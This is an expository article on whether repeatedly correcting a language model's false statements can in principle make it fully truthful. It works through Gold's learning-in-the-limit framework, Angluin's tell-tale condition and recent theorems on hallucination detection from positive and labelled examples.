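# Whether Correcting a Model's Errors Can in Principle Make It Truthful

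## The claim that correction will in the end remove every false statement

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Some of this text is false, and a fluent false output is commonly called a hallucination. Developers try to reduce such errors by correction, in which people or other programs check the model's output and mark the errors, and the developers then adjust the model. In the best-known correction procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's answers, and further training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely.

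Many people expect that correcting a model's errors for long enough will produce a model that says nothing false. Whether it must do so is partly a mathematical question. The theory of learning in the limit, which dates from the 1960s, is about what a learner can find out from a given kind of evidence in unlimited time. Computer scientists have applied it to language models since 2024.

### Who makes the claim

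In July 2023 Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates wrote that "over time, AI models can be taught to distinguish fact from fiction". Fortune (2023) quoted him in an article on whether hallucinations are fixable. In the same article, Shane Orlick of the writing-software company Jasper expected the technology to keep getting better but did not know whether it would ever be perfect. Orlick's forecast is more guarded, since an error rate can fall every year without ever reaching zero.

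On 20 June 2025, Elon Musk announced a more drastic kind of correction. He planned to have Grok, the chatbot of his company xAI, rewrite the whole body of human knowledge without its errors, and then to retrain Grok on the result (Ngo, 2025, *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok to rewrite*). The plan would correct the material Grok learns from, and Grok itself would identify the errors.

The claim also has a scholarly form. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) proved in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that a hallucination detector can always succeed in the long run if it learns from statements that experts have marked true or false. They wrote that their results provide "theoretical support for feedback-based methodologies" such as RLHF. The theorem is about a detector that judges whether a fixed model makes any false statement at all,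 so it would take a further argument to show that correction can produce a model that makes none.

AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, has a weaker version of the claim. In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), Paul Christiano considered situations in which no small number of decisions matters much. Christiano argued that a system may perform badly at first when its inputs change, but "will eventually adapt" as long as developers keep training it on fresh data. The argument assumes a good training objective and retraining fast enough to keep the damage in between small. Christiano's target is for the total shortfall over T decisions, compared with an ideally aligned system, to grow no faster than a constant times the square root of T. Such bounds can be proved for convex training problems, which are mathematically simple, and Christiano expected something similar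 for neural networks on heuristic grounds. If the constant is one, the total can reach 100 after ten thousand decisions and 1,000 after a million, while the permitted average falls from 0.01 to 0.001. The bound therefore allows errors to continue forever as long as they become rarer, which is good enough when the stakes are low but does not guarantee that the model will ever stop making mistakes.

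### What "truthful" means

"Truthful" needs a strict definition before anyone can prove anything about it. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a test made of questions that invite popular misconceptions, defines an answer as truthful if and only if it avoids asserting a false statement. A claim counts as true only if it describes the literal truth about the real world, so a tenet of astrology counts as false even though it is correct within astrology. Lin and colleagues pointed out that a model answering "No comment" to every question is perfectly truthful by this definition, so they also scored informativeness.

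Let K be the truth set, the set of all true statements, and let G be the set of statements the model would make. The model is truthful when G is a subset of K. The empty set is a subset of every set, so a model that makes no statements is truthful. If that were an acceptable result, correction could achieve it by switching the model off. The claim is therefore interesting only for a model that still makes statements. The model's breadth, which is how much of K its output covers, is separate from its truthfulness.

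### The five parts of the claim

Call any rule that turns the evidence so far into a new guess, or into a new model, a learner. The claim then rests on four premises:

1. There is a fixed truth set, and it belongs to the candidate class, which is the collection of possible truth sets that the learner takes into account.
2. Every false statement that the model would make comes up for checking sooner or later.
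3. The verdicts are correct.
4. Corrections persist, and finitely many of them are enough.

People often add a conclusion that does not follow from these four:

5. Someone can tell when the work is done.

Premise 1 makes one assumption about the world and one about the learner. The first is that a sharp and stable line separates true from false, although Karbasi and colleagues concede that some real statements do not fall easily on either side. The second is that the learner's possible answers include the actual truth set from the start. If they do not, no amount of evidence will lead the learner to it.

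The second premise is about coverage. A falsehood that the model would produce only in reply to a question nobody has asked yet stays in G until a verifier (whoever or whatever marks statements true or false) checks it or another correction happens to remove it.

Premise 3 is a high standard even for careful people. Lin and colleagues gave an outside validator 100 of their questions, each with one true and one false answer, and the validator disagreed with them about which answer was true on seven. They suspected that some of the mistakes were the validator's, but either they or the validator must have been wrong each time. Musk's plan also raises the problem of who the verifier is. The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge* recalled that in February 2025 an xAI employee had instructed Grok to ignore sources that described Musk or Donald Trump as spreading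 misinformation. xAI confirmed the change and said that nobody had authorised it.

The argument depends on premise 4 more than the premise's wording suggests. Suppose that a model would assert infinitely many falsehoods and that each correction removes exactly one. Even if every falsehood is eventually removed, there is no date by which they are all gone, because infinitely many remain after any finite number of corrections. For all of them to be gone by some date, corrections have to generalise, so that a single verdict changes what the model says about infinitely many statements that nobody has checked. Whether this is possible depends on the candidate class. If a learner knows that either all the even-numbered statements are true and all the odd-numbered ones false, or the reverse, one verdict settles the whole list. If every conceivable set of statements is a candidate, a verdict on one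 statement gives no information about any other.

Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Axios (*AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, 2026) that developers also optimise their systems for goals other than truth, such as speed and user satisfaction, and that any such goal will erode the truth. If Klein is right, a later round of training may undo a correction made in an earlier one.

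Part 5 calls for a certificate, a signal that appears only when the evidence so far guarantees that the current output is free of error. People sometimes announce, without such a certificate, that the errors are gone. For example, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said in a CNBC interview that generative AI is "no longer hallucinating". The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims AI no longer hallucinates, apparently hallucinating himself* called the statement factually incorrect and noted that no technical breakthrough supported it.

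### Gold's game

The standard way of making premises like these precise comes from E. Mark Gold, who described it in a technical report in 1964 and in the journal article *Language Identification in the Limit* in 1967. Gold studied how a learner could acquire a grammar, and he defined a language as the set of strings of letters that its grammar allows. Recent work uses the same mathematics but interprets each string as a statement and each language as the set of statements that are true in a particular possible world. Since every statement is a finite string over a finite alphabet, the statements form an infinite list, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

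The game has two players, a learner and an adversary. Both know the candidate class, which in the recent papers is a list L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on. The adversary secretly chooses one candidate as the truth set K. It also chooses the order in which the evidence arrives. At each step t, the learner receives one more piece of evidence and names a candidate as its guess, and the game continues forever. In the version that Karbasi and colleagues use, the learner may also ask whether a given statement belongs to a given candidate, but never whether it belongs to K.

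Gold compared two kinds of evidence. The abstract of the 1967 article, which the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography reprints, calls them "text" and "informant":

- Positive examples (text) are a stream of true statements in which every true statement appears at least once. The order is arbitrary and repeats are allowed. No false statement ever appears.
- Labelled examples (informant) are a stream in which every statement on the list appears at least once, each with a correct mark, true or false.

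The learner identifies K in the limit if, after some step t*, its guess is correct and never changes. It may make any number of wrong guesses before t*. A candidate class is identifiable in the limit if a single learner can do this for every K in the class and every permitted order of the evidence. The step t* may depend on K and on the order, it can be arbitrarily late, and the learner need not be able to detect that it has passed.

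Lecture notes from the University of Cambridge stress that learnability in this sense is a property of a class of truth sets. Any single truth set is trivially learnable, by a rule that outputs it from the start and ignores the evidence. Learning is difficult only when one rule has to work for many possible truth sets.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) gives the example of an ornithologist who inspects ravens one after another to find out whether all of them are black. A bold method answers "yes" after the first black raven and switches to "no" if a raven of another colour turns up. Whatever colour the ravens are, this method changes its answer at most once and ends on the right one. A cautious method that never goes beyond the evidence also finds the right answer if a raven of another colour turns up, but if all the ravens are black, it never answers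 and so fails. To succeed in the limit, a method must therefore make guesses that might be wrong.

Labelled examples are an ideal form of correction, and the rules of the game guarantee several of the premises. K comes from the candidate class (premise 1), every statement gets a verdict (premise 2), and the verdicts are right (premise 3). The learner can also use all the evidence it has received, so nothing forces it to lose a correction, which is part of premise 4. The rest of premise 4, that finitely many corrections are enough, has to be proved as a theorem. The definition does not include part 5.

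Human raters check what a model has said, whereas the adversary in Gold's game presents statements without regard to the learner's guesses. Gold also studied a version in which the learner chooses which statement gets the next verdict, and proved that this choice does not make any more classes identifiable. In the original game, the learner can already get a verdict on any statement by waiting for it to turn up, and the definition of identifiability does not count the time this takes.

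### From grammars to language models

The philosopher Hilary Putnam discussed learning of this kind in 1963, before Gold. His *Trial and error predicates and the solution to a problem of Mostowski* (1965) loosened the notion of a decision procedure to let the procedure change its answer finitely many times before settling. Gold found that labelled examples suffice for quite complex grammars, while positive examples alone do not suffice even for the regular languages, one of the simplest classes in use. In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which classes positive examples can identify.

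Shafer (2021) writes in *Language Identification in the Limit* that the definition remained popular until Leslie Valiant introduced "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning in the 1980s. A PAC learner sees random examples and must, with high probability, be nearly right after a number of examples that can be stated in advance.

This line of work revived in 2024, when Kleinberg and Mullainathan, in *Language Generation in the Limit*, kept Gold's adversary but required only that the learner eventually produce new true statements, not that it identify the truth set. They proved that this is always possible for a list of infinite candidate sets. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), replaced the adversary's list with random samples and asked whether a model can avoid hallucinations and still express the full range of the language.

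### What the game leaves out

Gold's learner has unlimited computing time and evidence without mistakes, and the statements have no probabilities attached. The recent papers often leave out prompts too. Karbasi and colleagues defend these simplifications because they strengthen negative results. If a learner with unlimited computing power and flawless data still fails, the obstacle lies in the task, and better hardware will not remove it.

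This defence applies only to negative results. A positive result in the game means that the evidence contains enough information and that some rule can eventually extract it. The rule may still be far too slow to run, and t* may be later than any date that matters. Karbasi and colleagues' support for RLHF rests on a positive result of this kind. It gives a reason to collect verdicts on false statements, but no estimate of how many a real model would need.

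Leaving out probability is different, because an adversary makes the learner's task harder. A learner that fails against the worst possible order of evidence might do well when the evidence arrives at random. Karbasi and colleagues reply that their results carry over to randomly generated data. Even then, a negative theorem rules out only a learner that meets the definition's exact standard for every candidate in the class. The history of Gold's negative theorem is a reason to interpret such results carefully. Many cognitive scientists took it as the mathematical form of an argument that children, who hear few corrections, must be born with some knowledge of language. Johnson (2004), reviewing that use, noted that views differ about what the theorem shows.

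Some recent work takes computation and probability into account. *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) starts from a model that covers the whole target language but also produces a great deal outside it. So much of its output is wrong that a few random samples are, with high probability, all errors, and the procedure can treat them as negative examples without asking a verifier. It then looks for a hypothesis that excludes them and repeats the step, reducing hallucinations each round. The number of negative examples needed per round grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate hypotheses. Identification in the limit never provides such a bound, but this one applies only when the number of candidates is finite.

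### The at-most-one-false example

A very small candidate class is enough to separate most of the questions that the claim raises. Take the infinite list of statements 1, 2, 3 and so on, and suppose that at most one of them is false. Either all of them are true, or exactly one is false and nobody knows which. The candidate class then consists of

- K₀, the set of all the statements, and
- for each number n, the set Kₙ, which contains every statement except statement n.

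The class is infinite, but its members are nearly identical, since any two disagree about at most two statements. It resembles the ravens, though it allows at most one exception. If the truth set is K₅, a stream of positive examples contains every statement except statement 5, in some order, and nothing marks the omission. A stream of labelled examples contains every statement, so statement 5 eventually appears with the label "false", whether at the third step or the three-billionth. If the truth set is K₀, both streams contain every statement, and every label in the labelled stream is "true".

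## Learning from true statements alone

Positive examples are easier to collect because nobody has to mark errors. Karbasi and colleagues compare them to pretraining, the first stage in building a language model, in which the model learns from a huge collection of text without feedback on its own output. But in the at-most-one-false example, no learner can identify the truth set from a stream of true statements alone.

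### A learner that changes its mind forever

Suppose a learner is meant to identify every candidate in the example, K₀ and each Kₙ. The adversary can defeat it as follows.

1. The adversary withholds statement 1 and presents statements 2, 3, 4 and so on. If this went on forever, it would be a complete stream for K₁, so the learner must at some point guess K₁. Say that it does so after statement 40.
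2. The adversary now presents statement 1. This rules out K₁, but the evidence still fits K₀, and it fits K₄₁, K₄₂ and every later candidate too.
3. The adversary withholds statement 41 and presents 42, 43 and so on, until the learner guesses K₄₁.
4. It then presents statement 41, withholds the next statement that it has not yet shown, and continues in the same way.

If the learner never makes the guess that the adversary is waiting for at some stage, the adversary withholds that stage's statement forever. The stream is then complete for the corresponding Kₙ, which the learner has failed to identify. If the learner makes every one of these guesses, each withheld statement eventually appears, so the stream contains every statement and the truth set is K₀. But the learner has then guessed "all but one" infinitely often, with a different exception each time, so it never settles and fails to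 identify K₀.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari (2025) give this proof in *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit*, with the integers in place of numbered statements. The adversary does not need to see the learner's guesses during the game. A learner is a fixed rule, so anyone who knows the rule can work out its guesses and write down the whole stream before the game starts.

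A cautious learner always guesses that the lowest-numbered statement it has not yet seen is the false one. If the truth set is K₅, statements 1 to 4 eventually appear, statement 5 never does, and the learner settles on K₅. If the truth set is K₀ and the statements arrive in numerical order, it guesses K₂, then K₃, then K₄, and never settles. A bold learner that always guesses K₀ is right only when the truth set is K₀. A compromise learner guesses K₀ until the lowest-numbered missing statement has been missing for 1,000 steps, then guesses that this statement is false. The adversary can defeat this learner by delaying one statement after another for a little more than 1,000 steps each.

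The cautious learner's guesses eventually contain only true statements, which is enough for Kleinberg and Mullainathan's weaker goal of generation in the limit. But if no statement is false, the learner cannot find that out.

Charikar and colleagues asked how much it would help to let the learner name several candidates at each step and count it as successful if, from some step on, one of them is always correct. In the example where at most one statement may be false, two guesses are enough, because the learner can always name K₀ and the cautious learner's guess. If at most two statements may be false, two guesses are not enough. Three are enough by a theorem in the same paper, which states that k guesses suffice exactly when the candidate class can be split into k parts, each of which a learner can identify with single guesses. Here the three parts are the cases with no false statements,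 exactly one, and exactly two. For some other classes, no fixed number of guesses is enough.

A learner that knows that exactly one statement is false can find it with the cautious rule. Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007) mention this class as a well-known learnable one in their survey of the field, *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*. The task becomes impossible only when K₀ is added to the list, that is, when the learner has to allow for the possibility that there are no errors.

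### Guesses that are too large

The general cause is that true statements can expose only one kind of error. If a guess leaves out a true statement, that statement eventually appears in the stream and refutes the guess. But if a guess contains every true statement and some false ones, nothing in the stream will ever conflict with it. An ornithologist who believes that all ravens are black may one day see a white one and be corrected, but a learner that receives only true statements never sees a false one.

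An obvious remedy is to guess the smallest candidate that fits the evidence, since the stream will expose a guess that is too small. Linguists and computer scientists have called this the subset principle. Lange and colleagues remark that it is easier to state than to follow. In the at-most-one-false example, there is no smallest candidate. After statements 1 to 40, the candidates K₄₁, K₄₂, K₄₃ and so on all fit, and none of them contains another. A computer program can also identify some classes only if it sometimes guesses too large a set and later withdraws the guess, even though no evidence contradicted it.

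Gold proved in 1967 that no learner can identify a candidate class from positive examples if the class contains every finite set of statements and at least one infinite set. This negative result comes from the same asymmetry.

Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, gives a short proof that needs only part of such a class. It uses a chain of candidate sets, each a proper subset of the next, together with their union. For example, the candidates could be {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, plus the set of all statements. The adversary repeats statement 1 until the learner guesses {1}, then adds statement 2 until the learner guesses {1, 2}, and so on up the chain. If the learner never guesses the current set, the adversary adds no new statements, and the learner fails on that finite set. If the learner always reaches the current set, the adversary eventually presents every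 statement, but the learner keeps changing its guess and so fails on the set of all statements.

If the candidates are all the finite sets and no others, a learner can identify the correct one by always guessing exactly the set of statements it has seen so far. Adding even one infinite set to the candidates makes identification impossible. Positive examples therefore do not suffice for the regular languages, which include all the finite sets and many infinite ones.

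The proof that these classes are hard to learn depends only on how the candidates are related, not on how complicated any one of them is. If no two candidates share a statement, one example identifies the truth set, however complicated the candidates are. People have often misunderstood this, and Johnson collects examples from cognitive science, including the idea that the difficulty comes from the complexity of human grammar.

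Johnson also responds to the philosopher Jesse Prinz, who proposed that children might predict what they will hear and treat a failed prediction as evidence that their rule is wrong. This would give them negative evidence without any correction. Similarly, a language model could treat a claim's absence from a large body of text as a sign that the claim is false. Johnson replies that Gold's theorem applies to every learner, including those that reason from absence. The 1,000-step compromise is one such learner, and the adversary defeats it by presenting true statements late.

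### Angluin's condition

Gold's theorem does not cover the at-most-one-false example, in which every candidate is infinite and the sets K₁, K₂, K₃ and so on do not form a chain. Angluin's theorem of 1980 covers both cases. It states exactly when positive examples are enough:

A class of candidate sets is identifiable in the limit from positive examples if and only if every candidate L has a finite subset T such that no candidate that includes all of T is a proper subset of L.

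Angluin called such a set T a tell-tale of L. Once all of T has appeared in the stream, the truth set cannot be a smaller candidate inside L, so the learner can guess L. The truth set may still be a larger candidate or one that only partly overlaps with L, but then a statement outside L will eventually appear and refute the guess.

Tell-tales are enough for the learner to eventually settle on the truth set K. At step t, the learner goes through the first t candidates in order and guesses the first one that contains every statement seen so far and whose tell-tale has appeared in full. Each candidate can start to qualify at most once and stop qualifying at most once, and K eventually qualifies for good, so the guess settles on some candidate L. No statement in the stream falls outside L, so L contains all of K. L's tell-tale has appeared, so K contains it, which means that K cannot be a proper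 subset of L and must equal it.

Lange and colleagues sketch a proof that tell-tales are also necessary. It begins with a learner that identifies L. Some finite run of statements from L must bring this learner to a guess that no further statements from L will change. Otherwise the adversary could present every statement in L in an order that kept the learner changing its guess forever. Let T be the set of statements in that finite run. If another candidate containing T were a proper subset of L, the adversary could present the same run and then continue with statements from the smaller set only. These all belong to L, so the learner would keep guessing L and be wrong forever.

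The existence of tell-tales is enough for a learner that may follow any rule, computable or not. If the learner has to be a computer program, it also needs a procedure that lists the tell-tales' members, as Mehrotra, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit*.

In the at-most-one-false example, the condition fails only for K₀. No candidate is a proper subset of K₅, so any finite subset of K₅ can serve as its tell-tale, and the same is true of every candidate except K₀. Suppose a finite set T were a tell-tale of K₀. If n is larger than every number in T, then Kₙ contains T and is a proper subset of K₀, which the condition forbids. So no finite collection of true statements is enough to support the guess that all the statements are true.

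Adding one statement to the list can change this. Statement 0 reads "statements 1, 2, 3 and so on are all true", and it belongs to the truth set if and only if nothing on the original list is false. The set {0} is then a tell-tale for the case where everything is true, because no other candidate contains statement 0. The learner can follow the cautious rule until statement 0 appears and then guess that everything is true. Deleting statement 0 makes the class unidentifiable again. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, describe identification as "brittle" because removing a single item can have this effect. The general statement lets the learner establish that everything is true, which no finite number of particular statements could do, but it helps only if the source of the examples already knows that nothing is false.

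The sets of multiples of each whole number form a class that meets the tell-tale condition. For each whole number i, let Lᵢ contain i, 2i, 3i and so on. The single number i is a tell-tale of Lᵢ. If another candidate Lⱼ contains i, then i is a multiple of j, so every multiple of i is also a multiple of j. Lⱼ therefore contains all of Lᵢ and cannot be a proper subset of it.

A learner can identify this class by guessing the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far. If the truth set is the even numbers and the stream begins 12, 20, 8, 6, the divisor is 12, then 4, 4 and 2, and it stays at 2 from then on. The set of all whole numbers, L₁, also fits the evidence throughout, but the learner can still identify the truth set because it has a good reason to prefer a smaller set.

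This class has a property that Angluin called finite thickness, which means that each statement belongs to only finitely many candidates. The number 12, for example, is a multiple of only six numbers. Finite thickness guarantees tell-tales. A tell-tale for L can start with any statement in L. Only finitely many candidates contain that statement, so only finitely many of them can be proper subsets of L. For each of these subsets, we add one statement that is in L but not in the subset. The result is a finite set that no candidate smaller than L contains. The at-most-one-false example lacks finite thickness because every statement belongs to all the candidates but one.

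A richer example is the class of pattern languages. As *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026) recounts, Angluin introduced these in 1979 and showed that positive examples can identify them, despite Gold's negative results for broader classes. A pattern is a string of fixed letters and variables, such as *axbx*, where *x* stands for any non-empty string. Replacing *x* with *cc* gives *accbcc*. A string can come only from patterns no longer than itself. There are finitely many of those, ignoring differences in variable names, so the class has finite thickness. This argument fails if variables may also stand for the empty string, because a long pattern can then produce a short string. Daniel Reidenbach later proved that the modified class is not learnable for several alphabet sizes.

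Whether positive examples are enough therefore depends on what the learner can rule out beforehand. It can succeed if it knows that the truths follow a pattern of this sort, but not if it must consider both "everything here is true" and "everything here is true with one exception, which could be anywhere". Ordinary factual claims probably fall into the second case, because the truth of one claim often doesn't settle whether many others are true.

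### Detecting hallucinations and identifying the truth

Karbasi and colleagues proved that, with positive examples alone, finding out whether a given model is truthful is possible for exactly the same candidate classes as learning the whole truth, even though the detector only has to answer yes or no.

In their game, the adversary chooses a truth set K and a stream of positive examples, as before, and also a set G of everything the model would say. At each step the detector receives one more true statement. It can make finitely many queries about whether a particular statement belongs to a particular candidate or to G, and then it outputs whether G contains a false statement. It succeeds if all its outputs are correct from some step onwards. A candidate class admits detection if one detector succeeds for every K in the class, every stream for K and every set G. The theorem is that a countable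 class, one whose candidates can be put in a numbered list, admits detection if and only if it is identifiable in the limit.

One half of the proof turns an identifier into a detector:

1. At step t, pass the new example to the identifier and obtain its current guess.
2. Go through the first t statements on the list of all statements.
3. If any of them belongs to G but not to the guess, announce that the model hallucinates. Otherwise announce that it does not.

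The identifier eventually settles on K as its guess. If G lies inside K, the detector will find no offending statement from then on. If G contains a false statement, the first one has some position on the list. Once the detector has reached that position and the identifier has settled, the detector will find that statement at every step.

The other half turns a detector into an identifier, which is more surprising, since the detector gives only yes-or-no answers about one model. The identifier gets around this by treating each candidate as if it were a model:

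1. At step t, take the first t candidates and discard those that lack a statement already seen.
2. For each remaining candidate Lᵢ, run a separate copy of the detector on the examples so far, with Lᵢ in the role of G.
3. Guess the first remaining candidate that its copy of the detector declares free of hallucinations.

Any candidate before K on the list that lacks a true statement is ruled out when that statement appears. The stream alone would never rule out the earlier candidates that contain all of K and something more, but as models they make false statements, so the detector eventually rejects each of them. K always fits the evidence, and the detector eventually approves it. Since only finitely many candidates come before K, all of this has happened after some step, and the guess is K from then on.

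The second half also explains why detection is hard. A detector has to rule out guesses that are too large, but positive examples can only rule out guesses that are too small. In the at-most-one-false example, suppose the model asserts every statement. The detector must then determine whether any statement is false. The adversary withholds statement 1 until the detector reports a hallucination, then reveals it and withholds another, and so on. The detector therefore either misses a false statement forever or raises false alarms infinitely often.

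Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the definition of their game with the multiples of whole numbers. They take K to be the even numbers and compare a model that produces the multiples of 4, all of which are in K, with one that produces the multiples of 3, not all of which are. They then mistakenly state that their theorem, together with Angluin's, implies that no detector exists for this class. The class meets Angluin's condition as they define it, with {i} as the tell-tale of Lᵢ, the set of multiples of i, so their own theorem implies that a detector exists.

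The detector computes the greatest common divisor of the examples so far and rejects the model if, among the first t numbers, it finds one that the model would produce but that is not a multiple of this divisor. Once the divisor has reached 2, the detector accepts the multiples of 4 and rejects the multiples of 3 as soon as it checks the number 3. Karbasi and colleagues are right that L₁ always stays consistent with the examples, so keeping a list of consistent candidates does not identify K. But this does not show that every other method fails. The mistake affects only their illustration, not the proof of the theorem. The at-most-one-false class would have worked as an illustration.

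The theorem also depends on allowing infinite sets G. If the model would make only finitely many different statements, a detector can report a hallucination until every statement of the model that it has found so far has also appeared among the examples. If the model is truthful, all its statements eventually appear and the detector permanently stops reporting a hallucination. If it is not, at least one statement never appears and the detector keeps reporting a hallucination. This works for every candidate class. A real model with a limit on answer length has only finitely many possible outputs, so the theorem does not strictly apply to it. But this detector only looks up each claim in the stream, and there are so many possible answers that the wait would be impractically long. The infinite version is a reasonable way to ask whether a detector can do better than looking up claims.

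Karbasi and colleagues see their result as an explanation of experiments in which language models did poorly at spotting errors without outside help. The connection is loose, because a detector can be right for as long as anyone observes it and still fail by the theorem's definition, while poor performance in an experiment may have causes unrelated to identification. The theorem is better evidence about which kind of data can help, since detection becomes possible for every countable class once experts also label false statements.

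### If the evidence arrives at random

The adversary in these proofs arranges text to confuse a particular learning algorithm, but nobody arranges the text on the internet that way. Johnson similarly objects that a child has to learn only from normal surroundings, where the streams that defeat every learner may never occur. Johnson compares the theorem to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which implies that no accurate calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic but causes no trouble for the calculators people use.

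The order of the examples can matter a great deal. Gold found that if a sufficiently simple program (a "primitive recursive" one) generates the stream, and the learner may name a set by giving a program that lists its members, then the learner can identify every set that a computer can list from positive examples alone. The learner can search for the program that generates the stream. Each wrong program eventually predicts a wrong next item, so the learner can reject it without inferring anything from an item's absence. Johnson calls this result an anomaly and sees no interesting psychological interpretation for it. The result also seems hard to apply to training data, since nobody expects a simple program to predict the exact order of human writing.

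In the stochastic version of the game, which is more realistic, the statements arrive at random. As Mehrotra and colleagues define it, the adversary chooses K and a probability distribution that covers the statements in K. The learner receives independent random draws from this distribution and must still settle on K. Citing 1988 work by Angluin, Mehrotra and colleagues report that exactly the same classes are identifiable from random draws as from the adversary's streams, so Angluin's condition determines identifiability in both versions.

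The adversary no longer controls the order of the statements, but it still controls how rare each true statement is. In the at-most-one-false example, suppose the truth set is K₁ and the learner guesses K₁ with high probability after, say, 10,000 draws. Now change the distribution so that statement 1 is true but appears only once in a billion draws on average. The learner will almost certainly not see it in the first 10,000 draws, so it will still guess K₁, which is now wrong. Repeating this with further statements, each much rarer than the one before, leads to a distribution in which every statement is true and has some chance of appearing, yet the learner is more likely than not to be wrong at infinitely many steps.

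Charikar and colleagues describe how fast a learner can succeed on random data. If a class is identifiable, some learner's probability of error falls exponentially with the number of examples. Otherwise, no learner can guarantee that its probability of error goes to zero, even slowly. The exponential rate depends on the unknown distribution, so the learner cannot use it to work out how many examples it needs.

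Mehrotra and colleagues show that random and adversarial streams are no longer equivalent when the learner must also keep its data private, meaning that changing a single example may change the probabilities of its outputs only slightly. Private learners can identify every class that meets Angluin's condition when examples are drawn at random, but no private learner can identify even the two-candidate class of K₁ and K₂ from an adversary's stream.

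The reply to Johnson's objection also assumes that the learner knows nothing about how rare a true statement can be. A learner might instead know that statement n, if true, appears in each draw with a probability of at least 1 in 2ⁿ. If statement 10 is true, it then has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of appearing in each draw, and the probability that it is still missing after 10,000 draws is at most about 1 in 17,500. The learner can guess K₀ by default and guess Kₙ only when statement n has been missing for so long that its absence would be extremely improbable if it were true. If the learner makes this standard stricter at a suitable rate as the draws go on and as n increases, the expected number of false alarms is finite, and with probability one it settles on the right answer.

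A statement's absence can therefore be evidence that it is false, provided that the learner knows how often it would have appeared if it were true. Estimating this may be realistic for well-known facts, but it is much less so for obscure ones. Even in the example, the number of draws needed grows quickly and may reach billions for statement 30.

The argument also requires every true statement to have some chance of appearing. Kleinberg and Wei studied streams that permanently leave out some true statements. Suppose exactly one statement is false, as in the version the cautious learner can solve, but the stream contains only even-numbered statements. If the false statement is odd-numbered, the learner cannot identify it, because the true odd-numbered statements never appear either.

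## Learning from statements marked true or false

True statements alone cannot show a learner that its guess includes a false statement, but labelled examples can. A complete stream of labelled examples eventually presents every statement with its label, so it contradicts any wrong guess, whether the guess includes a false statement or leaves out a true one.

### The first candidate that fits

Gold's learner for this kind of evidence works from a fixed list of the candidates, L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, and at each step guesses the first one that agrees with every label so far. Zeugmann and Zilles (2007) call this method identification by enumeration in *Learning Recursive Functions*, a survey of four decades of work on the subject.

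The method identifies the truth set for every countable class. Suppose the truth set K first occurs at position k in the list. Each of the k − 1 candidates before it disagrees with K about at least one statement. That statement appears after finitely many steps, and its label rules the candidate out. Eventually the labels rule out all k − 1 candidates. Correct labels never rule out K, so the learner guesses K from then on. The learner only moves down the list and never past K, so it changes its guess at most k − 1 times.

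For the at-most-one-false example, suppose the list begins with K₀ and continues with K₁, K₂, K₃ and so on. The learner guesses that every statement is true until some statement n is labeled "false", and then it guesses Kₙ. It changes its guess at most once, and never if every statement is true. A list in a worse order can require more changes. If K₀ came after K₁ to K₁₀₀₀ and the labels arrived in numerical order, a learner in a world without falsehoods would still reach K₀, but it would have to change its guess 1,000 times.

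The class also has to be countable. A learner bases each guess on a finite run of labels, and there are only countably many such runs, so a given learner can guess only countably many sets across all possible streams. An uncountable class, such as the class of all sets of statements, therefore always contains truth sets that the learner would never guess. This restriction is fairly mild, because the truth sets definable in a given formal language form a countable class, since each definition is a finite text.

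### Choosing which statements to check

Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback*, proved that a learner can also identify every countable class if it receives a stream of true statements and can ask at each step whether one statement of its choice is true. The learner asks about the statements in numerical order and guesses the first candidate that fits the statements and answers it has received so far.

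Gold found that letting the learner choose its questions makes no more classes identifiable. It does change the time of success, which now depends on the truth set and not on the order of the stream. Each candidate listed before K has a lowest-numbered statement on which it disagrees with K. Once the learner has asked about the highest-numbered of these statements and has reached K's place on the list, its guess is correct and stays correct. If the truth set is K₅, the learner identifies it with the fifth question, whereas an adversary who controls the order of the labels can withhold statement 5 for three billion steps. The class as a whole still has no deadline, since the false statement may have any number.

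The verifier helps only if the learner can keep asking questions without limit. Bai and colleagues showed that any fixed number of questions gives no extra power to a learner that only has to generate new true statements, and their argument also works for identification. The learner can replace the verifier by answering its own questions from the stream. It counts a statement as true if the statement has already appeared and as false otherwise, and it redoes its calculation at every step. True statements eventually appear and false ones never do, so after some step all of its finitely many answers are correct. In the at-most-one-false example, a learner that has received a thousand answers of "true" still has the same problem with the rest of the list.

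### Detection with a checklist

Labelled examples also make hallucination detection possible for every countable class. Karbasi and colleagues prove this with a detector that checks whether the model would make any of the statements marked false so far. The detector reports a hallucination if the model would make at least one of them, and reports none otherwise.

The proof has two cases. If the model is truthful, it would make none of the statements marked false, so the detector never reports a hallucination. If the model would make a false statement, that statement eventually appears marked false, and the detector reports a hallucination from then on.

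This detector does not use the candidate class. It would work just as well if any set of statements could be the truth set, so the theorem holds even without the assumption that the class is countable. The detector only checks the model against a list of known errors, so every alarm is correct, but a model that raises no alarm may still make errors that nobody has marked yet.

The method depends entirely on the assumption that every statement eventually gets a label. Suppose that verifiers label only the even-numbered statements, that only statement 7 is false, and that the model asserts everything. The detector never reports an error, and no other detector could do better, because the labels are the same as they would be if every statement were true. People also cannot come close to labelling everything. There are 10⁶⁰ sequences of 20 words from a vocabulary of 1,000, most of them nonsense,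 and a verifier who checked a billion per second would need more than 10³³ times the age of the universe.

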